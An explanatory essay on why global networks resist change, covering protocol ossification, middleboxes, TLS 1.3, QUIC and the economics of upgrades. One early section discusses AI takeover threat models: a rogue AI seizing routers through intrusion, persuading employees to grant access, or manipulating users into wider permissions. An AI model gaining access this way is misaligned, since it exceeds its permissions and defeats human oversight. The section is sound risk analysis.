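# Infrastructure inertia and how fast a highly capable AI could change global networks

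## What does it mean to change a global network, and who can do it?

The internet is a collection of separately owned networks that exchange data under shared rules, or protocols. Its most basic protocols take decades to replace. IPv6, the newer version of its addressing system, took about thirty years to reach roughly half of users. Infrastructure inertia is the resistance to change of a network in use, and it comes from the network's equipment, its owners' incentives and the need to stay compatible. People who worry that an AI could take power from humans disagree about whether this inertia would slow a highly capable AI. Some imagine it taking over the internet in moments, while others expect it to face the same obstacles as human engineers.

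Who can change a global network depends on the kind of change. An engineer who wants to rewrite the rules of addressing needs thousands of strangers to cooperate, while a thief who steals a router's password can change the network without anyone's cooperation. A single web request passes through systems run by most of the people whose cooperation might matter.

### A web request from phone to server

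Suppose someone at home uses a phone on Wi-Fi to open a link to a bakery's website. The browser writes a short request for the page in HTTP, the protocol of the web, and the phone encrypts it with another protocol, TLS. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, numbers the data so the receiving computer can put it back in order and detect gaps. IP, the Internet Protocol, puts the data into packets, small units that each carry the numerical addresses of the sender and destination. Wi-Fi then carries the packets across the room.

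Engineers describe this arrangement as a stack of layers, with applications such as HTTP at the top, then transport (TCP), then IP, then the physical link. Each layer carries data from the layer above without reading it, so a new application needs no new version of TCP or IP. In principle, only the two ends have to understand HTTP and TCP. The makers of the phone's browser and operating system can change one end with a software update, and whoever runs the bakery's server controls the other. But every router along the way also has to read IP.

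Before the phone can send the request, it needs the bakery's IP address, but the link contains only a name. The phone finds the address through the domain name system (DNS), a distributed directory that turns names into addresses. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that the household's internet provider usually runs, though some people choose one from a company such as Google or Cloudflare. If the resolver has a recent answer stored, it returns that. Otherwise it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for the name's ending, such as ".com". Those refer it to the servers that hold the bakery's own records, which return the address. Different organisations run the different levels. The bakery, or the company that hosts its site, can edit the bakery's record at any time, and visitors go to the new address once old copies expire, often within hours.

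Changing DNS itself is much harder than changing a record in it. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, describe a DNS extension that some servers mishandled. Resolvers worked around the problem by disabling the extension for those servers. Removing that workaround took a "flag day" in 2019, a date on which many parties make a change together. It worked, but Thomson and Pauly say it required "an enormous coordination effort", and a small number of incompatible servers and the names they served became unreachable for most users.

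Once the phone has the address, it opens a TCP connection. It sends a packet proposing the connection, the server replies, the phone confirms, and the request follows. All of these packets pass through the home router, a device that forwards packets towards their destination. The router also swaps the phone's private address for the one public address that the household shares, and it usually contains a firewall that drops unexpected traffic from outside. This makes it a middlebox, a device between two communicating computers that inspects, changes or blocks traffic. The household or its provider owns the router, and the manufacturer writes its software. Offices and mobile carriers run larger middleboxes. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) places the private networks behind such devices at the "edge" of the internet and the providers' networks at its "core". A provider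 cannot reconfigure a firewall that belongs to an office.

The request now reaches the provider's routers. Private carriers own much of this infrastructure, as Roll Call's *Who Really Runs the Internet?* (2013) explained. Each router looks up the packet's destination in a table and sends the packet out on the matching link. The global table is long, and the fastest routers hold it in costly specialised memory built into the machine. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, points out in APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) that buyers therefore have to estimate the table's size years ahead. If the estimate is too low, the router has to be scrapped early.

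Routers learn what to put in the table through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which runs between networks. Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the announcement with those it has already received, and if the new path is better, it stores that path and announces it onwards with itself as the next step. When a path disappears, a withdrawal message spreads in the same way, and each router switches to the best alternative it has stored. According to APNIC, there is "no single authoritative view" of the routing table, and each network's view of the internet is slightly different.

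On 17 October 2026 a router in Japan had routes to 79,532 separate networks, 11,176 of which carried traffic for others, according to an automated report on the mailing list of RIPE, a forum for European network operators. The average path ran through 4.7 networks. Requests to the largest websites often cross fewer, since big content companies connect directly to consumer providers. On a path of average length, though, two or three networks sit between the customer's provider and the bakery's hosting company, and those networks usually have no contract with the customer or the bakery.

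As with DNS, changing the routes that BGP carries is different from changing BGP itself. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture cleaned up its routes. By APNIC's count, it withdrew 3,122 address blocks and was announcing 23 the next day. The department needed nobody's permission, and routers around the world adjusted. By contrast, each network decides for itself whether to adopt ASPA, a newer safeguard in which a network publishes a signed list of its upstream providers so that others can spot false routes. A report posted to the mailing list of NANOG (2026), the North American operators' group, counted 556 networks with such records, up from 87 a year earlier but still only about 0.5% of all networks.

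At the far end, the packets arrive at a server in a data centre. The bakery probably rents the server from a hosting company, which owns the hardware and often chooses the software and the protocols the server accepts. The reply then travels back, possibly through a different set of networks.

### Who writes the rules

Several bodies coordinate all this, but their power is easy to overrate. According to a chart from ICANN (2013), the nonprofit that coordinates the top of the naming system, five regional registries hand out IP addresses, but no person, company, organisation or government runs the internet.

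The protocols mostly come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has participants rather than members, more than 7,000 in any one year, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The IETF publishes its specifications as numbered documents called RFCs, and manufacturers, software developers and network operators choose whether to implement them. The IETF says it does not control "or even patrol" the internet. Alvestrand defines a standard as a description of how to do something if you want to do it, with no attempt to require anyone to do it or to check up on those who say they do.

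Mark Nottingham, a long-time participant in internet standards work, recalls that newcomers sometimes bring a proposal to the IETF and assume that publication will lead to adoption. The usual reply is the title of Nottingham (2024), *There Are No Standards Police*. He writes that for every success on the scale of HTTP, hundreds of published standards never caught on. Pressure to follow a standard comes from other users. For example, a website has to work with the browsers people have, so anyone who wants one has to follow the standards those browsers follow.

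Governments, unlike standards bodies, can compel a network to change. The United States set a legal deadline of June 2009 for ending analogue television broadcasts, which Thaler (2017) cites as an example of a fixed deadline in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*. The broadcasters all answered to one national regulator, but no regulator has that authority over 79,532 networks around the world. Thaler considers timelines "impossible to impose on uncoordinated transitions at the scale of the Internet".

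### Four kinds of change

A replacement is a change to a shared protocol that many independent owners must each install. The textbook case is the move from IPv4, the older addressing system, to IPv6. For the bakery's customer to reach the site over IPv6 from end to end, the owners of the phone, the home router, the networks in between and the bakery's host must all agree to support it. Because the two versions are not compatible, Thaler explains, the owners must either all switch at once, on a "flag day", or run both versions side by side for a period. A flag day becomes impractical or impossible with a large number of owners, and running both versions costs money for as long as it lasts. Bugs in existing equipment can also block a replacement that everyone wants. Thomson and Pauly name IP, BGP, DNS and TLS as protocols in which such bugs can prevent some changes.

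An overlay, which is a new service that runs on top of existing protocols without changing them, avoids most of this. Two friends create one when they install a new messaging app. They have to agree to use it, the developer has to run some servers, and usually an app store has to list it. The carriers in between forward the messages like any other packets, without being asked for permission.

Other changes go through a control point, a single organisation or system that can change many machines at once, such as a phone maker's update server. When the company releases a security fix, millions of phones may install it overnight because their owners left automatic updates on when they bought them. The owners gave general consent back then, but the phone maker makes the decision about this particular fix.

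Intrusion means taking control of machines without their owners' permission. For example, an intruder can scan the internet for home routers that still have the factory password, log in and install their own software, and the owners may never find out. An intruder still needs a way in, whether a password or a software flaw, and their code has to run on the existing equipment.

These can combine. A browser update may deliver one company's share of a replacement, and an attacker who breaks into one organisation's update server can reach every machine that takes updates from it. To judge speed, it helps to count the separate owners who must agree before a change works: thousands for a new version of IP, a handful for a messaging app, one for an automatic update, and none for a break-in.

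### A highly capable AI, and AI takeover

Here, a highly capable AI means a system that is better than human experts at software, planning and persuasion but has no authority over machines it does not run. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, a term that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

Discussions of powerful AI often merge what a system is able to do with what it has the authority to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capabilities from its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer, and from its permissions, meaning what people have authorised it to do. An AI might design a better routing protocol in an afternoon but have no login for any router between the phone and the bakery. An operator might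 grant it access because it is useful, it might persuade an employee to let it in, or it might find a flaw and break in. The playbook advises planning for a form of the second possibility, in which future systems manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. If a rogue AI, one acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, seized a million home routers and lost them a month later when the providers cleaned up, that would be a serious and perhaps very expensive incident, but not a takeover. Stix and colleagues would class it at most as "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain, though at great expense. They reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent harm on the largest scale, such as human extinction. A takeover is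 also permanent, but people could survive it.

None of this shows how likely a takeover is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in models available up to mid-2025. They judged the risk "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The review covers active loss of control, in which an AI works against human oversight. It excludes passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until nobody can effectively oversee them. An AI that gained power over networks this way would have its owners' permission at every step.

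## Why do devices along the path block new protocols?

In principle, only the phone and the bakery's server need to process TCP, so their makers could agree on a new feature and start using it the same day. But the middleboxes between them also process TCP, and many handle only the forms of it that were common when the manufacturer wrote their software. Engineers call this ossification, meaning that a protocol can no longer change because so many devices and programs depend on its present form.

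### How a middlebox breaks an extension

TCP's designers left room for additions. The header of each packet has space for options, which are short labelled fields that request extra features, and a computer ignores any option it does not recognise. If the phone and the server both support a new option, the phone puts it in its opening packet, the server puts a matching option in its reply, and both turn the feature on. An older server that does not support the option replies without it, and the two use ordinary TCP.

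Some middleboxes disrupt this exchange by dropping any packet with an unfamiliar option, so the phone waits for a reply that never comes. Others strip the option out and forward the rest of the packet. Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011) explain in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* that the damage then depends on which packet loses the option. If a middlebox strips it from the opening packet, the feature stays off and nothing else goes wrong. If it strips the option only from the reply, the server may have switched the feature on while the phone has not. Stripping it only from the data packets that follow would be worse still, because both ends would then rely on a feature that does not work.

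Rewriting packets causes subtler problems. TCP numbers the data a phone sends, starting from a number the phone picks. Many operating systems used to pick predictable starting numbers, which helped attackers insert forged packets into other people's connections. Some firewall makers responded by having the firewall substitute a more random starting number and adjust all the later numbers to match. This fails when a new TCP option includes one of the phone's original numbers. The firewall adjusts the header but not the option, which it doesn't recognize, so the option refers to the wrong data when it reaches the server.

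To share the household's public address, the home router keeps track of port numbers, which appear in the headers of both TCP and UDP, a more basic transport protocol. Huston (2025), in *Ossification and the Internet*, points out that address translators like this one drop packets that use any other transport protocol. Designers who want a new transport protocol to work in people's homes therefore have to wrap it in TCP or UDP.

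Each failure makes the next one more likely. When developers find that an extension fails for some of their users, they turn it off or never release it, so hardly any traffic contains it. Developers of network devices often test their products against traffic on real networks, according to Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, an account from inside Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. If the extension is missing from that traffic, the next generation of devices may block it too. Sullivan cites the Google engineer Adam Langley, who compared an unused part of a protocol to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. According to Honda and colleagues, IP's own options had been unusable for twenty years by 2011.

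Ossification can happen even when no device inspects traffic. Most packets on the internet are at most 1,500 bytes long, a limit that Huston traces to a compromise about delay on the shared 10-megabit office networks of fifty years ago. Networks are now so fast that the original reason no longer applies, but the limit is built into much of the equipment, and engineers have not agreed on a replacement.

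### How often it happens

Between September 2010 and April 2011, Honda and colleagues measured 142 networks in 24 countries, including those of homes, cafes, mobile carriers, offices and universities. Volunteers ran a small program that sent specially built packets to a server in Japan, on a network without middleboxes. The server copied the headers it received into its reply, so the program could compare them with the headers it had sent.

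At least a quarter of the paths interfered with TCP in some way beyond basic firewalling. On the port for ordinary web traffic, 14% of paths removed an unknown option from the opening packet, compared with 6% on the port for encrypted web traffic. Among mobile carriers, 8 of 20 removed the option on the ordinary web port. But no path dropped the packet because of the option. Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP if they negotiated each new feature in the opening packets and fell back to ordinary TCP wherever that failed.

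They were less optimistic about a proposal to enlarge the space for options and judged it unsafe to deploy as it stood. The space is still only 40 bytes. Fifteen years later, Bonica and Li (2026), in *TCP Extended Options*, proposed another experiment to find out whether a larger space could be deployed.

The 2011 sample was small and far from random. Many volunteers came from the IETF community, and 41 of the networks were in Japan. One of the paper's reviewers wanted up to a hundred times as many paths. Tests like this one may also miss failures. Honda and colleagues found that every path that let an unknown option through at the start of a connection also let it through later. But in *Lessons learned*, a talk about Apple's experience with two TCP features, Paasch described connections that opened normally and then stopped working because the new feature had disrupted a middlebox's record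 of the connection. Paasch noted that most measurement campaigns look only at the opening exchange.

Later studies cover far more of the network. APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) describes a survey of 52.8 million paths, of which 38.9% crossed at least one middlebox. Most of those middleboxes were harmless, but about 6.5% of paths were potentially impaired, and 0.1% had a device that blocked the traffic outright. Ulukapi's *Investigating Middlebox Deployment and Characteristics in Dutch Autonomous Systems* reports interference on 4% of paths in a survey of 989 networks. These figures suggest that outright blocking is rare and milder interference fairly common. They are not evidence of a decline since 2011, because each team tested different things from different places.

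Hilal, Albakour and colleagues (2026), in *Path-impairing Middlebox ASN-IP Lookup Service*, found interfering middleboxes on the way to six times fewer IPv6 address blocks than IPv4 ones, so switching from IPv4 to IPv6 can sometimes avoid them. But the number of such devices in IPv6 has tripled since 2022. Up to 87% of the interference involved Multipath TCP, an extension that lets a phone spread one connection across networks such as Wi-Fi and mobile. Hilal and colleagues suspect that default settings cause some of this interference, which would mean that some operators are blocking the extension without having decided to.

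Hardening can also ease. IPv6 allows additions through extension headers, which earlier studies found that networks filtered heavily. According to a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), covering more than 23,000 networks, some of these headers now get through about as often as plain traffic.

### Why a few failures are too many

Low failure rates add up along a path. Suppose three devices stand between the phone and the bakery's server, and each passes a new packet format 95% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of connections that succeed is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so about one connection in seven fails. To get the failure rate below 1%, each device would have to pass the new format about 99.7% of the time.

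Real devices do not fail independently. Offices buy the same firewall and leave it on the same settings, and a person's own firewall is on the path to every site they visit. If the three devices always failed together, only 5% of connections would fail, but the people affected would lose every connection. Sullivan describes something close to this in early trials of a new version of TLS, where some users could reach every website with the old version but none with the new one.

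The 14% in the example happens to match the share of paths on which Honda and colleagues lost their option, but their connections still worked without it. A browser maker can accept that one user in seven never gets an optional feature, but it can't switch on a format by default if one connection in seven then fails. Users will blame the browser because the sites worked the day before the update, and they can easily install another browser.

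Browser makers tolerate far less than 14%. When the new version of TLS was causing about 1.5% more failures in Firefox, someone on the working group's mailing list asked what rate would be acceptable. Rescorla (2017), who was reporting on Firefox's tests, had no exact figure but replied that at the existing rate Firefox would already have to fall back, that is, retry with the old version if a connection using the new one failed.

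Fallback keeps websites working, but it is slow because the browser has to wait for one attempt to fail before starting another. It can also be dangerous. Browsers used it when they introduced TLS 1.2, because some older servers dropped the connection when offered the new version instead of answering with one they knew. A browser could not tell a faulty server from an attacker interrupting the connection, so an attacker on the path could break each attempt until the browser tried SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS from the 1990s. In October 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that revealed encrypted information sent over SSL 3.0. The protocol was nearly abandoned by then, but fallback exposed most of the web to the attack. Firefox removed this kind of fallback in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, by which time most of the faulty servers had new software.

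### TLS 1.3 and its disguise

The designers of TLS 1.3 were therefore reluctant to rely on fallback. They were making the largest change in the protocol's history, including new cryptography and faster connection setup. By mid-2016 the specification was in its fifteenth draft.

Servers caused the first problem. A browser opens a TLS connection by stating the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version that both support. For historical reasons, TLS 1.2 is numbered 3.3, and TLS 1.3 was going to be 3.4. A server that knew only TLS 1.2 should have answered 3.4 with 3.3. Instead, in many of the tests, more than 3% of servers dropped the connection, as their predecessors had. David Benjamin of Google suggested leaving 3.3 in the old field permanently and listing the real versions in a new extension, which older servers would ignore. The working group adopted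 this in the sixteenth draft, and it worked with most servers.

In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and some connections failed because of middleboxes. Companies, schools and mobile carriers run these devices to inspect TLS connections, for example to block banned sites. TLS 1.3 had dropped some parts of the protocol that no longer did anything, including a session number and a message that announced the start of encryption. Some middleboxes required those parts and broke connections that lacked them.

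*Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) gives estimates of the extra failures ranging from almost none at Facebook to about 3.4% in Chrome. Sullivan reports a gap of six percentage points for Chrome. Two of the three companies found a problem they could not ignore, though no single figure is definitive because the teams measured different groups of users in different ways.

Rescorla set out a choice between falling back to TLS 1.2 and adapting TLS 1.3 to the middleboxes, and the working group chose to adapt it. Engineers followed an idea from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook and put back the useless fields so that the opening of a TLS 1.3 connection looked like TLS 1.2. Cloudflare explains one of the tricks. In TLS 1.2, middleboxes can read the certificate that proves the server's identity, but TLS 1.3 encrypts it. TLS 1.2 also has a shortcut for resuming an earlier connection, in which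 the server sends no certificate. The browser fills the old session number with a made-up value, which makes a new connection look like a resumed one, so middleboxes don't block it over the missing certificate.

*Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports the best test of the disguise. About 160,000 copies of Firefox's test version tried to reach Gmail five times with each of TLS 1.2, the earlier draft of TLS 1.3 and the disguised form, in random order. The trial counted a failure only when all five attempts failed. The disguised form failed no more often than TLS 1.2, within the margin of error. The table compares this result with Sullivan's figures, converted from success rates to failure rates.

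| Trial | Failures with TLS 1.2 | Failures with undisguised TLS 1.3 | Failures with disguised TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare (Sullivan) | 2.2% | 3.9% | not tested |
| Chrome to Gmail (Sullivan) | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Later Chrome trial (Sullivan) | 1.4% | not reported | 1.2% |
| Firefox to Gmail (Rescorla) | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |

In December 2017 Google turned on the disguised version for 95% of people who had installed the new release of Chrome. A few products still broke, and this time Google named them. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) listed several Canon printers, a Cisco firewall and possibly Avast's antivirus software. Google had bought a printer and a firewall to reproduce the faults. Canon planned a fix, but Benjamin noted that few people update their printers.

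Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 then turned TLS 1.3 on for everyone, and its share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% in May 2018. Most of the faulty devices were still in place. According to the slides of *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, when a researcher reported products that could not handle a new version number, Cisco replied that once a device was past its last day of support, "we can't do anything about them". The designers had to work around equipment that nobody was going to repair, so TLS 1.3 connections still open with the version number of TLS 1.2, and Sullivan expects that no later version will be able to use the old version field either.

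### Keeping the hinges moving

Developers can get version negotiation wrong for years without finding out, because nothing fails until a new version appears. By then their code is in products all over the world. GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), another of Benjamin's proposals, makes these mistakes cause failures sooner.

The idea is to reserve a set of meaningless values and have browsers scatter them through ordinary connections, in places where a real extension or version number might one day appear. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one rejects the connection, so its developer discovers the mistake when first testing the server with a popular browser, while it is still easy to fix. This works only if widely used software such as Chrome sends the values, because server developers can dismiss a failure that occurs only with an experimental browser.

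GREASE has limits. Benjamin aimed it at servers, and Sullivan warns that middleboxes can still harden. It also cannot reveal a device that fails on one particular real value. The Canon printers broke because their encryption software used extension number 40 for an old experimental feature, and the drafts of TLS 1.3 used the same number for part of the key exchange. GREASE could not have exposed that clash, because it sends only reserved values that no real feature uses.

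### How QUIC got through

TLS 1.3 got past the middleboxes by looking like an older protocol. QUIC, a transport protocol that began at Google, prevents them from reading most of what it sends.

Google wanted QUIC because of a weakness in TCP. A web page consists of many pieces, and browsers usually fetch them over one connection. But TCP delivers data strictly in order, so a single lost packet holds up everything behind it, including pieces that have already arrived. A fix inside TCP would have had to get through the middleboxes that Honda and colleagues measured, and to wait for operating system makers to add it, because TCP is normally part of the operating system. Home routers would have dropped an entirely new transport protocol.

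Google's engineers put QUIC inside UDP, which address translators already forward, so a home router handles a QUIC packet as an ordinary UDP packet with unreadable contents. The engineers also built QUIC into the browser and the server software instead of the operating system, so a new version could arrive with the next browser update. They encrypted nearly everything, including the acknowledgements that TCP sends unencrypted. According to the IETF's *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol*, once a connection is running, the header of the standard version shows only an optional connection identifier and one byte of flags.

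Huston (2019), in *A quick look at QUIC*, dates the protocol's development to 2012 and its first public release to August 2013, in version 29 of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. By 2017, QUIC was running on thousands of Google's servers around the world, according to *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017). That December, Mark Nottingham, then co-chair of the IETF's QUIC working group, wrote in APNIC's *Internet protocols are changing* (2017) that QUIC already carried more than 7% of internet traffic. The group hoped to finish the standard in late 2018 but published it in May 2021, almost eight years after the first release.

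The wrapping did not work everywhere. Some networks slow UDP down because their operators regard it as harmful or unimportant, and Google kept a list of networks on which it would not use QUIC. Even a small gap in the encryption seems to have caused trouble. *QUIC as a solution to protocol ossification* (Corbet, 2018) reports on a talk by Jana Iyengar, one of QUIC's developers. In the comments, a reader who attended the talk recalled Iyengar saying that Google had left one byte unencrypted and had run into problems when it changed that byte. The recollection is second-hand, but it fits what happened with TLS, where middleboxes came to depend on fields that no longer had any use.

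### Has encryption solved the problem?

Some engineers would say that encryption has mostly solved this problem, because a middlebox cannot come to depend on something it cannot read. Nottingham called encryption one of the best tools for keeping protocols able to change, and pointed to HTTP/2, the 2015 version of the web's protocol. Browsers effectively require encryption for HTTP/2, and it spread widely without much interference from networks. A later IETF (2021) document also lists protection from ossification among the benefits of encrypting transport headers. This argument is strong for features that concern only the browser and the server. QUIC's developers can now change most of the protocol in ways that no middlebox can detect.

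But encryption can hide only what the devices in between do not need to read. Routers still need the IP header, and resolvers the DNS question. Huston gives the example of Apple's Safari browser, which uses a new type of DNS question to find out whether a site supports QUIC. Many networks discard the answers to unfamiliar types of question, on the theory that only an attacker would send them. Around half of Safari users behave as if they never receive an answer, so even an encrypted protocol can depend on an older one that middleboxes can read. Huston expects ossification to keep returning in some form, as an "inevitable price of success", because large networks need stable equipment and treat anything unusual as a fault.

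Network operators also have reasons to want some visibility back. They used to diagnose slow connections by watching TCP's acknowledgements, but QUIC hides its own. The standard offers a small substitute, a single bit that flips once per round trip so that an observer can estimate delay. Researchers are also designing middleboxes specifically for QUIC. *QASM* (2026) describes a framework for devices that keep track of QUIC connections, and *PEMI* (2026) describes a design that improves their performance. The *PEMI* design reads as little of each packet as possible, changes nothing and forwards whatever it does not recognise. QUIC would stay easy to change if every manufacturer did the same, but nothing obliges them to, and two earlier designs that *PEMI* discusses would already need modification to work with a version of QUIC that uses several paths at once.

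So encryption has gone a long way towards solving the problem for the two ends of a connection, but has done little for IP and DNS. TLS 1.3 and QUIC needed cooperating software at each end, but did not require anyone to replace the devices in between. Google had Chrome at one end and Gmail at the other, while Firefox's developers worked with Cloudflare. They could try a format on real users, measure how many connections failed and revise it, usually within months. This is easier for large companies. An engineer with a better version of IP could not test it this way, even if they controlled both ends, because other people own the routers that would have to read the new header.

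## Why do operators put off upgrades that would benefit everyone?

Even if every router between the phone and the bakery's server could run a better protocol tomorrow, each network's operator would still have to pay for the upgrade, test it and take the blame if it broke something. The benefit would often depend on whether other networks upgraded too. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects favor protocols that are already popular, which makes it hard for a new one to get started.

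### The adoption threshold

A simple model makes the difficulty precise. Let c be the cost of an upgrade to one operator, s the benefit that operator gets if nobody else upgrades, b the extra benefit if everybody does, and x the share of operators that have upgraded so far. The operator upgrades when

s + b·x > c

or, rearranged, when x is greater than (c − s)/b.

Suppose upgrading costs an operator c = 10, brings it b = 25 if everyone else upgrades too, and brings it s = 0 if nobody else does, in any unit of money. If everyone upgraded, each operator would be 15 better off. But the first to upgrade pays 10 and gets nothing back, and the next few get back very little. No operator has a reason to upgrade until 40% of the others have, so the network can stay as it is indefinitely, even though every operator is acting sensibly given what the others are doing.

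The table shows what happens with other costs and benefits, keeping b at 25.

| Cost (c) | Benefit alone (s) | Share that must upgrade before the rest follow | Does anyone go first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40% | No |
| 10 | 3 | 28% | No |
| 2 | 0 | 8% | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | Yes |

Cutting the cost from 10 to 2 lowers the threshold to 8%, but the first operator still pays 2 and gets no benefit from upgrading alone. An AI that made upgrades cheaper would therefore not be enough to start adoption unless it brought the cost below s, the benefit of upgrading alone. If the cost is 2 and s is 3, the first operator gains 1 whatever the others do, and each operator that follows makes the upgrade more attractive to the rest.

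Engineers call a protocol incrementally deployable if early adopters benefit from it even when the rest of the internet does not support it. This definition, from *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), requires only that s is above zero. That may not be enough, because the benefit also has to exceed the cost, as the second row of the table shows.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Either everyone cooperates or nobody does, and both outcomes are stable. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, argues that much of the internet's resistance to change comes from being stuck in the worse outcome. Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, links this precisely to engineering, stating that if no alternative is incrementally deployable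 against the present state, that state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing alone.

### Unequal operators, subsidies and converters

The model treats all operators as identical, but in practice some value an upgrade more than others. Suppose the cost is 10 and a tenth of operators value the upgrade at 12 even if nobody else adopts it. They upgrade immediately, which adds 2.5 to the upgrade's value for everyone else. If the next group initially valued it at 8, its value to them is now 10.5 and they upgrade too. If they initially valued it at 7, its value to them is only 9.5 and adoption stops at a tenth. Two upgrades with almost the same average benefit can therefore reach very different levels of adoption.

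A large organisation can also pass the threshold by itself. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives the example of fax machines, which companies first bought to connect their own offices. It explains the success of SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, in the same way. An organisation that switched its own staff and servers to SSH got nearly the full benefit without waiting for anyone else to switch.

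Ozment and Schechter use a similar model, except that the benefit rises quickly at first and then levels off. With a full benefit of 2.5 and a cost of 1, the same ratio as 25 to 10, their formula puts the threshold at about 15% instead of 40%. The 15% figure is only illustrative, because the formula gives different thresholds for the same ratio in different units. The first operator to upgrade loses money with either benefit curve.

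Governments can change operators' incentives with fines or subsidies. A fine for not upgrading has the same effect as raising s, and it can work even if it applies only to enough operators to push adoption past the threshold. A subsidy lowers c. In the example with a cost of 10, the first operator would need a payment of 10, later ones would need progressively less, and those after the first 40% would need nothing. The subsidy averages about 2 per operator across the whole network, while the upgrade leaves each operator 15 better off before tax.

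Paying operators to upgrade is cheap in theory, but somebody has to know each operator's costs and be willing to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Thaler reports that governments tried tax breaks and mandates for IPv6, the largest case, but few were valuable enough to make much difference.

Converters between old and new protocols can both encourage and discourage upgrades. They let early adopters keep communicating with everyone else, which makes going first less of a disadvantage. They also let holdouts reach the adopters without upgrading, which gives them less reason to follow. Thaler adds that a converter can usually handle differences in format but almost never differences in meaning, and that one placed in the middle of a path is an attractive target for attackers. Running both protocols side by side has a similar drawback, since people may keep installing the old one.

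### When a whole path has to upgrade

Some upgrades do nothing until every network on a path has installed them. In the simple model, an operator's benefit grows in proportion to x, the share of networks that have upgraded. If upgrading costs c = 10 and the benefit at full adoption is b = 25, upgrading is worthwhile once x passes 40%. But suppose each of an operator's paths crosses four networks, including its own, and it gains only when the other three have also upgraded. If adopters are scattered at random, the chance of that is x × x × x, and the threshold rises to about 74%.

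*Quantifying Deployability & Evolvability of Future Internet Architectures via Economic Models* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studies this case in detail. In its opening example, three internet providers carry traffic along one path. Upgrading costs each of them $3. If all three upgrade, they earn an extra $12 between them, or $4 each, so each makes a profit of $1. If any of them holds back, any that upgraded lose their $3.

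Ye and colleagues then ask which outcome providers reach when each is slightly unsure what the upgrade is worth. The answer depends on what each provider gains when it joins. The first two gain nothing, and the third completes the path and collects its $4 share. These gains total $4, less than the $9 the three would spend, so the upgrade fails even though it would earn $12. It would succeed only if the total benefit reached $27, three times the cost.

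In general, the benefit has to exceed the cost multiplied by the average number of networks that must act on each path. This average is a harmonic mean that gives more weight to paths where the upgrade brings in more money. For GÉANT, a European network for research and education, the average is 3.3 if every network on a path must take part. Ye and colleagues use this to explain why few providers have turned on DiffServ, which gives some traffic a guaranteed quality of service, although many commercial routers support it.

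If only one network has to act, the factor is 1, which favours workarounds over replacements. Suppose another design offers the same service but needs only the provider nearest the customer to spend $9. Customers can get the service for $9 instead of $27, so nobody builds the version that needs three providers. According to Ye and colleagues, address translation beat a new version of IP in roughly this way, because one network could install it alone. Inside a data centre, one company owns the whole path, so it can adopt a new design as soon as the benefit covers the cost.

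The same analysis suggests that competition helps. When traffic can move to a route whose networks have all upgraded, the holdouts lose revenue and have a reason to join. Losing customers of the old service usually also gives providers a reason to upgrade, as long as no single provider carries too much of the traffic. The simple model omits this pressure, so it may overstate the threshold. However, Ye and colleagues assume that providers can bargain over a shared pot of extra revenue, which is generous for security upgrades, where the benefit is often that an attack does not happen. They also tested the theory mostly on technologies whose success or failure they already knew.

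### Why don't operators just agree to move together?

Ozment and Schechter discuss an earlier model by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which firms all switch to a new standard that would benefit everyone. The last firm to choose will switch if all the others have. The firm before it can foresee this and will also switch, and so on back to the first. This always happens as long as the firms are alike and all know it, even if the old standard is well established. Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argue that network effects seldom cause lasting failures in practice, because private deals or governments overcome them.

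This reasoning is convincing for three providers who know each other's business, but much less so for tens of thousands of networks. Their costs are private, many have never dealt with one another, and one pessimistic operator on a path can spoil the upgrade for the rest. Operators also lose little by waiting. Ozment and Schechter's model has no penalty for adopting late, and they note that the cost of adopting may fall as others go first. So even an operator who is confident that an upgrade will succeed may prefer to wait until many others have installed it.

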